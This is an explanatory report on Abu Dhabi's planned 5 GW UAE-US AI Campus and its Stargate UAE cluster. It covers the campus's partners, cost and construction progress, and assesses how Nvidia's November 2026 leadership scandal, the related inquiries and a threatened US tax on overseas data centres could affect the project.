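# Abu Dhabi's AI campus and the Nvidia turmoil of November 2026

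## The Abu Dhabi campus: what is planned and who is building it

The United Arab Emirates plans to build the UAE-US AI Campus, a 5-gigawatt (GW) group of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi, with American technology companies. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the work. The first large part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its builders have chosen chips from the American company Nvidia.

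That choice of supplier put the campus in the news in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November. Six days later, in the Fortune article *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, Hancock (2026) asked whether Nvidia's trouble would spread to the Gulf states, whose AI plans rely heavily on its products. Huang returned to his post on 23 November. How much such an episode can hurt the campus depends partly on how much of it exists, whose equipment goes into it, and which companies and governments have a say over it.

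### Data centres, GPUs and gigawatts

A data centre is a building full of computers that serve people elsewhere over a network. An AI data centre differs from others mainly in its processors. An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, and it must do an enormous number of multiplications and additions with them to produce each answer. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does thousands of these calculations at the same time, while the general-purpose processor in a laptop does only a few. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, which takes the same kind of arithmetic. Developers use GPUs to train a model, which can occupy tens of thousands of linked chips for months, and then to run it for users. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs used for AI.

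Companies give the size of these sites in electrical power. One gigawatt is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's recent GPUs draws more than 100 kilowatts, and nearly all of that turns into heat, which takes more electricity to remove. Developers also have to arrange power years ahead, often before they know which chips they will buy, so power is the one figure they can announce early.

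Power is only a loose guide to computing, however, because each generation of chips does more with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the project's first 200 MW will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, and the full 1,000 MW the equivalent of about 2 million. The entry is part of a directory that the research group compiles from satellite images, company statements and chip availability. The full project would have about eight times the computing of the first 200 MW with five times the power, presumably because the later buildings will get newer chips.

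Filling such buildings in Abu Dhabi requires export licences as well as money and electricity. An export licence is permission from the US government, normally given case by case, to send a controlled product to a foreign buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, which cover Nvidia's most capable GPUs.

### The plan of May 2025

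President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of the campus on 15 May 2025, during Trump's state visit to Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), described 5 GW of data centres on 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), the largest such site outside the United States. Nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply the electricity, and the site would also include a science park. Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, later gave a smaller area of 19.2 square kilometres, about nine times the size of Monaco.

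The case for the location rested on its closeness to users. The Commerce Department said that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Shorter distances reduce the delay between a user's request and the reply. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has spoken of reaching about four billion people. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, published in October 2026, noted that this figure is an estimate of potential reach and that G42 had named no overseas customers.

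The plan gave American companies a large part in running the campus from the start. The two governments agreed to regulate who may use the computers, and reserved the capacity for US "hyperscalers", the handful of companies that run cloud computing on the largest scale, and for approved cloud providers. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in a statement in the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that American companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services from them across the region.

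In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

### Who builds, who operates, who supplies

A week after the unveiling, on 22 May 2025, six companies announced the first part of the campus. Their joint statement, SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), divides the work as follows:

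- G42 builds the 1 GW cluster.
- OpenAI and Oracle, an American software and cloud company, operate it.
- Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, which join GPUs to a general-purpose processor.
- Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, provides the connections between the machines and the security around them.
- SoftBank takes part, though the statement gives it no specific task.

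Epoch AI thinks that G42 will probably own the chips and that OpenAI will use them. If so, G42, an Emirati company, needs Washington's consent to buy the chips, and OpenAI, the American tenant, depends on their delivery. Under the same partnership, the UAE is also to become the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that the cluster would let every UAE government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced models.

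South Korea, already a partner in the UAE's nuclear power station, became the seventh participant in November 2025. It agreed to supply computing power and energy infrastructure for Stargate UAE and to help build its power grid, as Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported.

G42 builds through its subsidiary Khazna Data Centres, which is developing the Stargate UAE site. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the president. He also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. G42's backers include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and Microsoft, which announced a $1.5 billion partnership with the company in April 2024.

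MGX is an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund that invests in AI companies and infrastructure. Mubadala and G42 were its founding partners in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoun chairs it. MGX is not one of the six companies that launched Stargate UAE, and its part in the wider bargain is mostly in America. According to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026), MGX and G42 lead most of the Emirati investment in AI there.

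The same few people therefore have roles on several sides of the project. Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs Mubadala, sits on Sheikh Tahnoun's council and represented the UAE in its economic talks with Lutnick. When G42, Mubadala and the UAE's embassy in Washington each report good progress in Abu Dhabi, their reports are not independent of one another.

### The other four gigawatts

Stargate UAE takes up a fifth of the planned capacity. The May 2025 announcement described the users of the rest only as American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* reported that in October 2025 Talal Al Kaissi, G42's acting group chief global affairs officer, said the company was "in deep discussions with other hyperscalers from the U.S." about the remaining 4 GW. Such discussions are some way from contracts, and developers rarely order chips for a data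 centre before it has a tenant. After Iranian attacks on the UAE in 2026, officials began to consider spreading this part of the campus over several sites, so its location is also uncertain.

### Size and cost

At 5 GW, the campus would be more than five times the size of the largest AI data centre now in operation. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, identifies that as Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, and estimates its capacity at 946 MW. Stargate UAE alone would be slightly larger than Colossus 2, and the first 200 MW would be about a fifth of its size. These comparisons somewhat overstate the campus's relative size, since American sites will have grown by the time it is finished. They are also inexact, because Epoch AI counts only the power that reaches the computing equipment, while it is often unclear whether announced figures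 include cooling.

The campus would be a heavy load for the grid of the UAE, a country of about 11 million people. At full capacity, it could consume power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Running continuously at 5 GW, it would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year.

Reuters put the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW. G42's announcement gave no price for the whole campus. If every further gigawatt cost as much as the first, the total would be between $150 billion and $190 billion. This is a rough extrapolation, because chips make up a large share of the cost and their prices in 2029 are unknown.

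### What stands on the site

Only a small part of the campus had visibly gone beyond planning. Epoch AI dates the first clearing of land to 9 June 2025. Its most recent satellite image, from 16 November 2025, shows two partly built halls of about 100 MW each and no clear sign of work on others. In October 2025 G42 called construction "well under way" in a statement carried in The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Al Mubarak told an investors' conference that by December more than 5,000 workers were on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete.

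War with Iran followed in February 2026. At the height of the war, state-backed companies took steps to protect the workers and kept building, people familiar with the matter told the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية (*Al-Eqtisadiah*) for its article *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* ("Gulf data centre projects press ahead despite the risks of war", 2026).

Since the launch, the companies have promised the first 200 MW for 2026, but the more exact dates have changed. In October 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Al Kaissi expected it by the end of 2026. Two months later, Al Mubarak said it would be ready in the third quarter. In May 2026, the UAE's embassy announced that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country and that the 200 MW would come online "very soon", as quoted in Mujtaba's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI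 Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. The embassy did not say whether the chips had gone to the campus. The third quarter passed without an opening. On 26 October, EconoTimes still described the 200 MW as expected in 2026, with no date from G42.

One official figure does not fit this sequence. In a statement on 5 June 2026, the UAE Embassy said that the first 500 MW, rather than the usual 200 MW, would come online by the end of the year, and another embassy text from the middle of the year repeated the figure. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, an embassy page updated after July, went back to 200 MW. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with the satellite evidence. Epoch AI estimates that a hall takes about a year and a half to build, so work on another 300 MW for December 2026 would have needed to start around the middle of 2025, but the November image shows only two halls. The embassy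 may have been counting capacity elsewhere in the country, but it gave no explanation.

As of early December 2026, there was no public report that any part of the campus was running. Epoch AI, which updated its entry on the campus on 18 November, lists current capacity as zero and projects that both halls will be operating in December. The entry relies on a year-old image of the site, and the projection is based on a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another of the seven emirates, which ran more than a year late and is now due in December 2026. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi halls looked three to six months behind the Ajman centre but were going up faster. The campus could have started running without an announcement, but that would be odd, since the partners have publicised the concrete and the steelwork. Most likely, the first 200 MW was close to completion but not yet in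 service, with a few weeks left to meet the original promise of 2026.

The remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE has a schedule, but there is little public evidence of construction. G42 said in October 2025 that the full gigawatt would take three years, which points to late 2028. Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028, which assumes that work on eight more halls would begin in stages from about December 2025. Epoch's entry has no newer image showing whether that work started, and the war began two months after that date.

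## What happened at Nvidia in November 2026

Customers waiting for Nvidia's chips had three possible worries in November 2026. The absence of Huang, who ran the company, could have unsettled its plans and its dealings with large buyers, but it lasted only eleven days. Doubts about Nvidia's compliance with US export controls, which matters to any buyer who needs an export licence, grew after he returned and were unresolved in early December. Problems with production or delivery would have delayed data centres directly, but there is no public evidence that the turmoil disrupted either.

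### From the first reports to the resignation

On 29 October The New York Times reported on Huang's close ties to a Chinese woman who worked for an Nvidia customer in Singapore. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, US intelligence officials believed that the Chinese government had recruited her to spy on him and possibly to influence policy. Later reports described the relationship as an affair and linked her to China's top spy agency. NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026) summarised this coverage but noted that NPR had not independently confirmed it. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations baseless.

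The affair matters to other foreign buyers because of Megaspeed, the Singapore company. American lawmakers feared that Chinese firms were obtaining restricted chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, or using them remotely (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). If Nvidia had been lax with a client like Megaspeed, the problem would go beyond its chief executive's private life.

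Nvidia's board opened an investigation on 8 November, led by a committee of independent directors. Nvidia said the board had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised. In an email to staff the same day, Huang admitted to being unfaithful to his wife and promised to cooperate. On 10 November Nvidia announced that the independent directors had hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to run the inquiry. The company then had neither a board chair nor a head of compliance, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*.

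The board lost confidence in Huang before the week was out. On 11 November the Times said he had had a second affair, with an Nvidia executive who reported to him, and the share price fell sharply. Huang resigned the next day as president, chief executive and director, 33 years after co-founding the company. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) reported that the board had already been preparing to oust him. NPR put Nvidia's value that day at more than $4 trillion, which works out at more than $165 a share.

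Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive. Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair. Jones said in Nvidia's announcement that he expected operations, customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption.

### Strong results, falling shares

Five days later Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, double the $57.0 billion of a year earlier. Data centres accounted for about 93% of revenue, and net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The quarter ended four days before the first report about Huang, so these figures cannot reflect how customers reacted to the scandal.

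Nvidia's forecast is more useful, because the company issued it after he had left. It expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, a rise of 12%. That quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Average weekly revenue would therefore rise only about 4%, compared with 20% in the quarter just reported. Part of the slowdown comes from China, where Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre processors after shipping $2.4 billion of its older Hopper products there in the previous quarter. Even so, the forecast gave no sign that Nvidia expected to deliver less.

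Huang had offered to return, but Jones said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back. Nolan (2026) recalled this statement in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*.

Investors also had reason to worry about a reported inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, which Bomey (2026) covered alongside the company's results in *Nvidia posts strong earnings amid Jensen Huang exit, reported SEC probe*. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that the SEC was examining whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors, according to IANS's *US securities regulator probing Nvidia's investor disclosures* (2026). On 20 November Reuters reported that the inquiry concerned accounting. Nvidia's shares, which had already been falling, were down about 13% that day, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated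 by America's SEC* (2026). Huang had left eight days earlier, so the fall was probably not a response to his departure alone.

### Huang's return

In a post on Sunday 22 November, President Trump urged Nvidia to rehire Huang, saying it would be the best thing for the company and the country (quoted in Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The board voted unanimously the next day to reinstate Huang.

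Nvidia said that meetings with Huang had satisfied the board about his candour and his ability to lead. It added that input from "senior levels" of the US government had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. The board had ruled him out only six days earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*.

Trump welcomed the decision. He said the attorney general had confirmed that Huang's return did not endanger national security and that officials had no evidence he had broken the law.

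These assurances may be true, but they are hard to check and came from an administration that wanted Huang back. AFP's *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (2026) noted that the board did not name the officials or reveal what they had told it. The public learned of the attorney general's view from Trump, who had already asked for Huang's return. Huang later told senators that Trump had phoned him twice during his absence. He also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

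The attorney general's reported finding concerned only Huang and did not clear the company. In the same statement, Trump said that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of its export control compliance.

Nvidia's shares rose about 26% early on 23 November, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index gained more than 5%. If Nvidia's shares had held their gain until the close, they would have ended about 10% above their level before the previous Friday's fall. The rise suggests that investors valued Huang highly, though the vote also removed uncertainty about who would run the company.

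Huang's absence was probably too short to change much for customers, since a new chip takes years to design and Kress told investors that the roadmap was on track. The greater risk was that he might have to leave again, because the board said its investigation would run to its conclusion. Stephen Witt, who wrote a book about Nvidia, told NPR that there was no obvious replacement and that it was unclear whether Nvidia could be the same kind of company without him. Huang also dealt personally with important buyers, including leaders in the Gulf. By then the directors had also come under scrutiny for their handling of the affair, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026).

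### What was still open in early December

When Huang returned, Nvidia said it had formed a board committee on national security and export controls, made up only of independent directors. It also began looking for a chief compliance officer, a new post.

On 4 December, Nvidia missed the deadline for filing its full quarterly report with the SEC. It had found "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. These are flaws serious enough to let a significant accounting error through. Nvidia said senior managers had failed to report relationships and to set the right tone. Combs (2026) reported in *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* that Huang's testimony to Congress also contributed to the delay. The rules gave Nvidia five more days to file.

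Nvidia also disclosed in its notice of the delay that it was re-examining certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan for compliance with US rules, as the newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026) noted in *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*. It listed fines or penalties among the possible consequences of any breach. Nvidia also withdrew its earlier assurances about its controls, though it said the weaknesses had not led to errors in past accounts.

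In early December the known inquiries stood as follows:

| Who is inquiring | Scope | Status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's independent directors | Whether Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive broke US law or company policy; his relationships with employees; the former sales chief's relationship with a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro; possible breaches of export controls | Under way since 8 November | Dina |
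| Nvidia itself | Whether certain shipments in Taiwan complied with US rules | Under way | Second Order by TKN |
| SEC | Whether disclosures misled investors; accounting | Known only from unnamed sources; the SEC does not comment | IANS, Slashdot |
| FBI | Huang's personal and business ties with the woman | Trump disclosed it in the week Huang resigned; unclear whether it outlasted the attorney general's finding | CBS News |
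| Senate Banking Committee | Export controls, smuggling to China and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed | Questioned Huang on 3 December; wants to hear Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December | Mollman and Feldman |
| House lawmakers | National security concerns about Nvidia's business dealings and Huang's relationship | Questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December | Mollman and Feldman |

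On 8 November, the stated subject of the board's own inquiry was the reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. Less than four weeks later, the inquiry also covered a second senior manager and Nvidia's compliance with export law.

At the Senate hearing, Huang conceded to the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Some members accused him of lying about Nvidia's chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Pete Ricketts, a Republican, called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors.

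Senators also asked about the government's role. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why officials had let Huang put national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, who had promoted the Abu Dhabi campus at its launch, in case he does not appear voluntarily. NPR expected another inquiry, into what the administration knew about Huang's relationship, once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Congress was also considering bills to tighten chip controls.

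As publicly described, these inquiries centre on China, Singapore and Taiwan, not the UAE, but their findings could still affect it. The Megaspeed case concerns suspicions that a buyer outside China helped Chinese users access restricted chips, and G42 is also a buyer outside China. If investigators conclude that Nvidia checked such customers poorly, US officials may ask for more proof of where chips go before they approve the next shipment.

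### Production and delivery

Nvidia designs chips, but other companies, chiefly in Taiwan, manufacture them. Their factories work from orders placed long in advance, so a change of chief executive would not stop them. On 17 November Kress said that Vera Rubin, the successor to the Grace Blackwell systems chosen for Stargate UAE, was "off to an explosive start". Nvidia was already shipping it to cloud providers including Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the future operator of Stargate UAE.

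Nvidia's supply commitments, the sums it has promised to pay for parts and manufacturing, had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. The company probably made most of these before the scandal, so they show that it had secured a lot of future production but are weak evidence about the effect of Huang's absence. All of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which had a strong incentive to reassure its customers, and a problem with orders made in November might take months to show. Even so, Nvidia gave a specific revenue forecast while Huang was away, and missing it by much would have hurt a company already facing an SEC inquiry.

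The scandal is most likely to delay deliveries through the review of shipments in Taiwan. Contractors there build Nvidia's chips into servers, and customers headquartered on the island accounted for $30.3 billion of the quarter's revenue, more than 25% of the total. Second Order by TKN argues that the new checks add another hurdle for buyers outside the United States. This is the newsletter's inference, since Nvidia disclosed that it was re-examining certain shipments but did not announce a halt. If the checks held up new orders, they would affect the Taiwanese server makers first, then customers waiting for finished machines, possibly including those in Abu Dhabi.

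## Three views of what the turmoil means for Abu Dhabi

In November 2026, commentators on the Gulf wrote mainly about politics and little about factories and shipments. They asked who would represent Nvidia to the region's rulers without Huang, and whether Washington would keep approving the sales. Some concluded that the turmoil put the Abu Dhabi campus at risk. Others thought that agreements between governments largely protected it. A writer in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, argued that Gulf companies might even gain. Most of these judgements date from Huang's eleven-day absence, when his return looked unlikely.

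### Huang's part in selling "sovereign AI"

Huang promoted "sovereign AI" to governments, the idea that a country should have its own computing capacity for AI instead of renting all of it from abroad. This opened a market for Nvidia beyond the big American cloud companies. The idea appealed to Gulf governments because, according to a primer by the Middle East Institute, a Washington research group, they expected that supplying both energy and large-scale computing would give them new leverage over other countries. The campus fits the idea of sovereign AI only loosely, since American companies will run its data centres.

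Huang did much of the selling in person. He was one of about 60 executives who joined Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, and he was with the president for the announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus, according to the newsletter International Intrigue. During the tour, the administration closed multibillion-dollar deals to sell chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Huang said soon afterwards that Trump wanted Nvidia to sell as many GPUs as possible around the world (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

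That November, Huang was among a small group of American technology leaders invited to meet the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, at the White House. Both men also attended an investment forum in Washington. Hours later the Commerce Department authorised exports of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42 and to Humain, the Saudi government's AI company, as Hancock recalled in Fortune. This sequence helps explain why Gulf leaders might have valued Huang as more than a supplier, because he knew them and had become close to the president whose officials grant the licences. The timing does not prove that he won the approval.

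### The case that the campus is at risk

Hancock argues that the Gulf states have built their AI plans around Nvidia's chips and investments in the company, so any dramatic change in its strategy would leave them vulnerable. Other governments are in the same position as Abu Dhabi. Humain said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and in October 2026 it announced a further project with Nvidia for about 27,000 GPUs. Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026), published on the day Huang resigned, also warned that the consequences for the region could be significant.

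According to Hancock, the more immediate concern for Gulf governments was that officials in Washington might become more reluctant to approve exports of advanced chips, which would slow construction across the region. The scandal had given lawmakers new arguments for several bills on chip controls. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, urged Congress to pass them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wanted export controls in the annual defence bill. Even without a new law, officials could delay shipments to Abu Dhabi by taking longer to review each licence.

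Analysts who spoke to The National for Cabral (2026), *How Jensen Huang's exit could reshape the AI power game*, had similar worries. They said AI diplomacy might become tricky without the relationships Huang had built. One of them, the geopolitical analyst Irina Tsukerman, thought a new chief executive might slow negotiations over Gulf computing facilities and make talks with Washington about access to processors harder. These were predictions, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s CEO Transition Puts Gulf Deals and China Strategy in Focus* (2026) noted that The National named no project whose schedule had changed.

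Sam Winter-Levy, who studies the geopolitics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave Hancock a more limited forecast. He said that Huang had been "the public face of Nvidia's sovereign AI pitch" and that his successor could not quickly replace his relationships with Gulf leaders. Winter-Levy assumed that Nvidia would honour its existing contracts in the region but focus more on compliance, including end-use checks, which establish who is really using the chips and for what. He also expected the company to make "fewer splashy announcements of new deals".

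This forecast is milder for Stargate UAE than for the rest of the campus. If Nvidia keeps its promises, Stargate UAE would mainly face extra checks. The other 4 GW still have no announced tenants and depend on new deals, which Winter-Levy expected to become rarer.

The most pessimistic commentators thought that nobody could fill Huang's place. In *Jensen Huang and the future of the AI boom*, Azhar (2026) contrasted Nvidia, which had no succession policy, with Apple, where Steve Jobs left a well-briefed successor in 2011. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, expected the real test to be how Nvidia carried out its strategy over the next one to three years, rather than its results over the next few quarters. G42 plans to fill most of Stargate UAE in those same years. Liu was speaking to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, for Chen and Yin's *After Jensen Huang's resignation,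 global chip sector may enter a new period* (2026), which also presented Huang's exit as an opening for rival chipmakers.

### The case that the campus is largely protected

Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, thought Huang's departure was unlikely to threaten Nvidia's existing partnerships in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. He told Hancock that the relationship had become "pretty solid and institutional". In his view, agreements that the governments had already made underpin Nvidia's sales to both G42 and Humain. On this account, the essential bargain is between Washington and Abu Dhabi, with Nvidia as the supplier for a deal both governments want.

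Soliman said that losing Huang as the main driver of the relationship "takes something off the table", though the overall direction would stay the same. Linda Sui, founder of the research firm Smart Analytics Global, reached a similar conclusion in The National's article of 19 November. According to EconoTimes, she expected existing partnerships to remain largely intact while Nvidia lost momentum in extending its influence abroad.

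The case is stronger if the agreements serve American interests as well as Emirati ones. When the Gulf deals were new, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, argued that they would bring huge sums of capital into AI infrastructure, relieve electricity shortages and benefit American suppliers, from GPU makers to cloud companies. None of these benefits depends on who runs Nvidia. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (2026), published in July after Secretary of State Marco Rubio toured the region, described the Gulf states as emerging partners in the physical infrastructure of AI. It said Washington no longer valued them only for oil, shipping lanes and military bases.

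The plans had also survived months of conflict with Iran, a harder test than a change of chief executive. In mid-October, Ruth Berry of Nvidia said that the company's AI plans in the Middle East "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Berry was speaking for a company with chips to sell, and two weeks before the first reports about Huang. Still, if the arrangement had depended heavily on goodwill between individuals, it might well have weakened during the war.

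### Trump's threat and the case that the Gulf could gain

The argument that the Gulf might benefit came later and drew on a second source of uncertainty, a threatened US tax on data centres abroad. At a White House news conference on 20 November, Trump said that American companies building data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He said that China would otherwise "take all of them", and that his administration would block a proposed data centre in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He did not say how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would begin.

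Trump admitted that he had not yet discussed the idea with his own officials. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) pointed out that the US Constitution gives Congress the power to impose federal taxes, so it is unclear how he could carry it out. The politics were easier to understand, since voters had backed limits on data centres in almost every local ballot on the subject earlier that month. Trump was urging communities to accept data centres and make the developers pay. "We want them to build it here," he said, as quoted in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026).

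*Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026) reports that at the same news conference Trump said he would love to see Huang "given a second chance". Within minutes, Gulf governments could hear the president both support the man who sold them chips and threaten the American companies that might use those chips in Abu Dhabi.

MEED, a business publication that tracks the Gulf's construction projects, treated Trump's tax threat as a new policy risk for $153 billion of planned work in *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026). Essaid (2026) took the opposite view in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, published in The National on 26 November, arguing that Nvidia's turmoil and the uncertainty over US policy could give the region's own technology companies an edge.

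One argument for this view is that American companies were already looking abroad for computing capacity because they were struggling to build enough at home. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), an analysis by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cited a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their local area. It also described slow grid connections and a shortage of large transformers, and said that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were positioning themselves to take some of the displaced demand. Some demand has to be met abroad anyway. In a comment included in Bragg's report, Ina Fried of Axios noted that companies often need data centres in other countries for reliability and fast responses, and to comply with laws on where data may be processed.

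A tax only on American companies that build in the Gulf would give them a reason to rent from Emirati builders such as G42, which would not pay it. Those builders could gain business and own sites that US cloud companies might otherwise have built for themselves. Nvidia's difficulties could also help Abu Dhabi, because rival chipmakers that see an opening have reason to court large buyers, and a buyer with land, money and electricity ready is in a good position to bargain.

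The campus's main vulnerability is its dependence on American tenants. Trump also said that "we're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", which goes further than taxing construction. If the eventual policy also penalised American companies for renting foreign capacity, G42 would lose the customers for whom the two governments reserved the campus. Essaid's optimism and MEED's caution therefore both depend largely on whether the policy would cover renting, which Trump had not specified.

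### What survived Huang's return

On 19 November The National's analysts thought Huang unlikely to return to Nvidia. His reinstatement four days later removed the premise of some predictions and left others standing:

| Claim | Who made it | After 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia loses Huang's personal ties to Gulf leaders | Winter-Levy, analysts in Cabral | No longer applies, unless the board's inquiry forces him out again |
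| The relationship loses momentum | Soliman, Sui | Much weaker, since both blamed his departure |
| Nvidia announces fewer new Gulf deals | Winter-Levy | Open; Huang may wish to avoid attention while inquiries continue |
| Nvidia takes more care over compliance | Winter-Levy | Stands; the inquiries give the company its own reasons |
| Existing contracts hold | Winter-Levy, Soliman, Sui | Stands, and looks safer |
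| Washington becomes more reluctant to approve chips | Hancock, Tsukerman | Stands; Congress questioned Huang after his return |
| Gulf companies gain from the uncertainty | Essaid | Made after his return |

Winter-Levy's prediction about compliance had some early support. On 17 November, while Huang was away, Nvidia said its trade compliance teams would report to the new board committee on export controls, according to EconoTimes. The forecast was about the vacancy, but the committee remained in place after the vacancy ended.

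How Huang came back may matter to Abu Dhabi as much as his return itself. In *Huang controversy*, an opinion article published two days later in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argued that the affair showed the global struggle over AI eroding the boundary between corporate interests and national security. A chief executive who owes his job partly to the president's support is well placed to ask for export approvals, but poorly placed to object if the president decides that data centres should be in the United States.

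### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is over whether the campus could use other chips. Hancock sees the Gulf as exposed only because it relies on Nvidia, while the hopeful case assumes that buyers have some choice. Al Majalla's *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?* described Gulf states as keeping the option of using Chinese technology, which it called "technological hedging". That option conflicts with Abu Dhabi's promise to cut AI ties with China. Switching to another American chipmaker would make Abu Dhabi less dependent on Nvidia but not on Washington, which also controls those exports.

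Soliman's view also depends on US permission being firm. An agreement between governments is a more secure basis for a project than one executive's friendships, but governments can change their minds. *Silicon Sandstorms*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, argued that under Trump access to American technology depends on "strategic loyalty" and often on the ability to pay. The UAE has offered both. But if permission rests on such a bargain, it may last only as long as the bargain suits Trump. On 20 November he announced a new policy on foreign data centres before telling his own staff.

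A separate dispute is whether Washington will tighten its rules because of the scandal. Hancock emphasised the pressure from Congress but acknowledged that Congress has limited direct power, because the executive branch issues export licences. Those who think the campus is safe are relying on that branch to keep approving chip exports while lawmakers investigate Nvidia.

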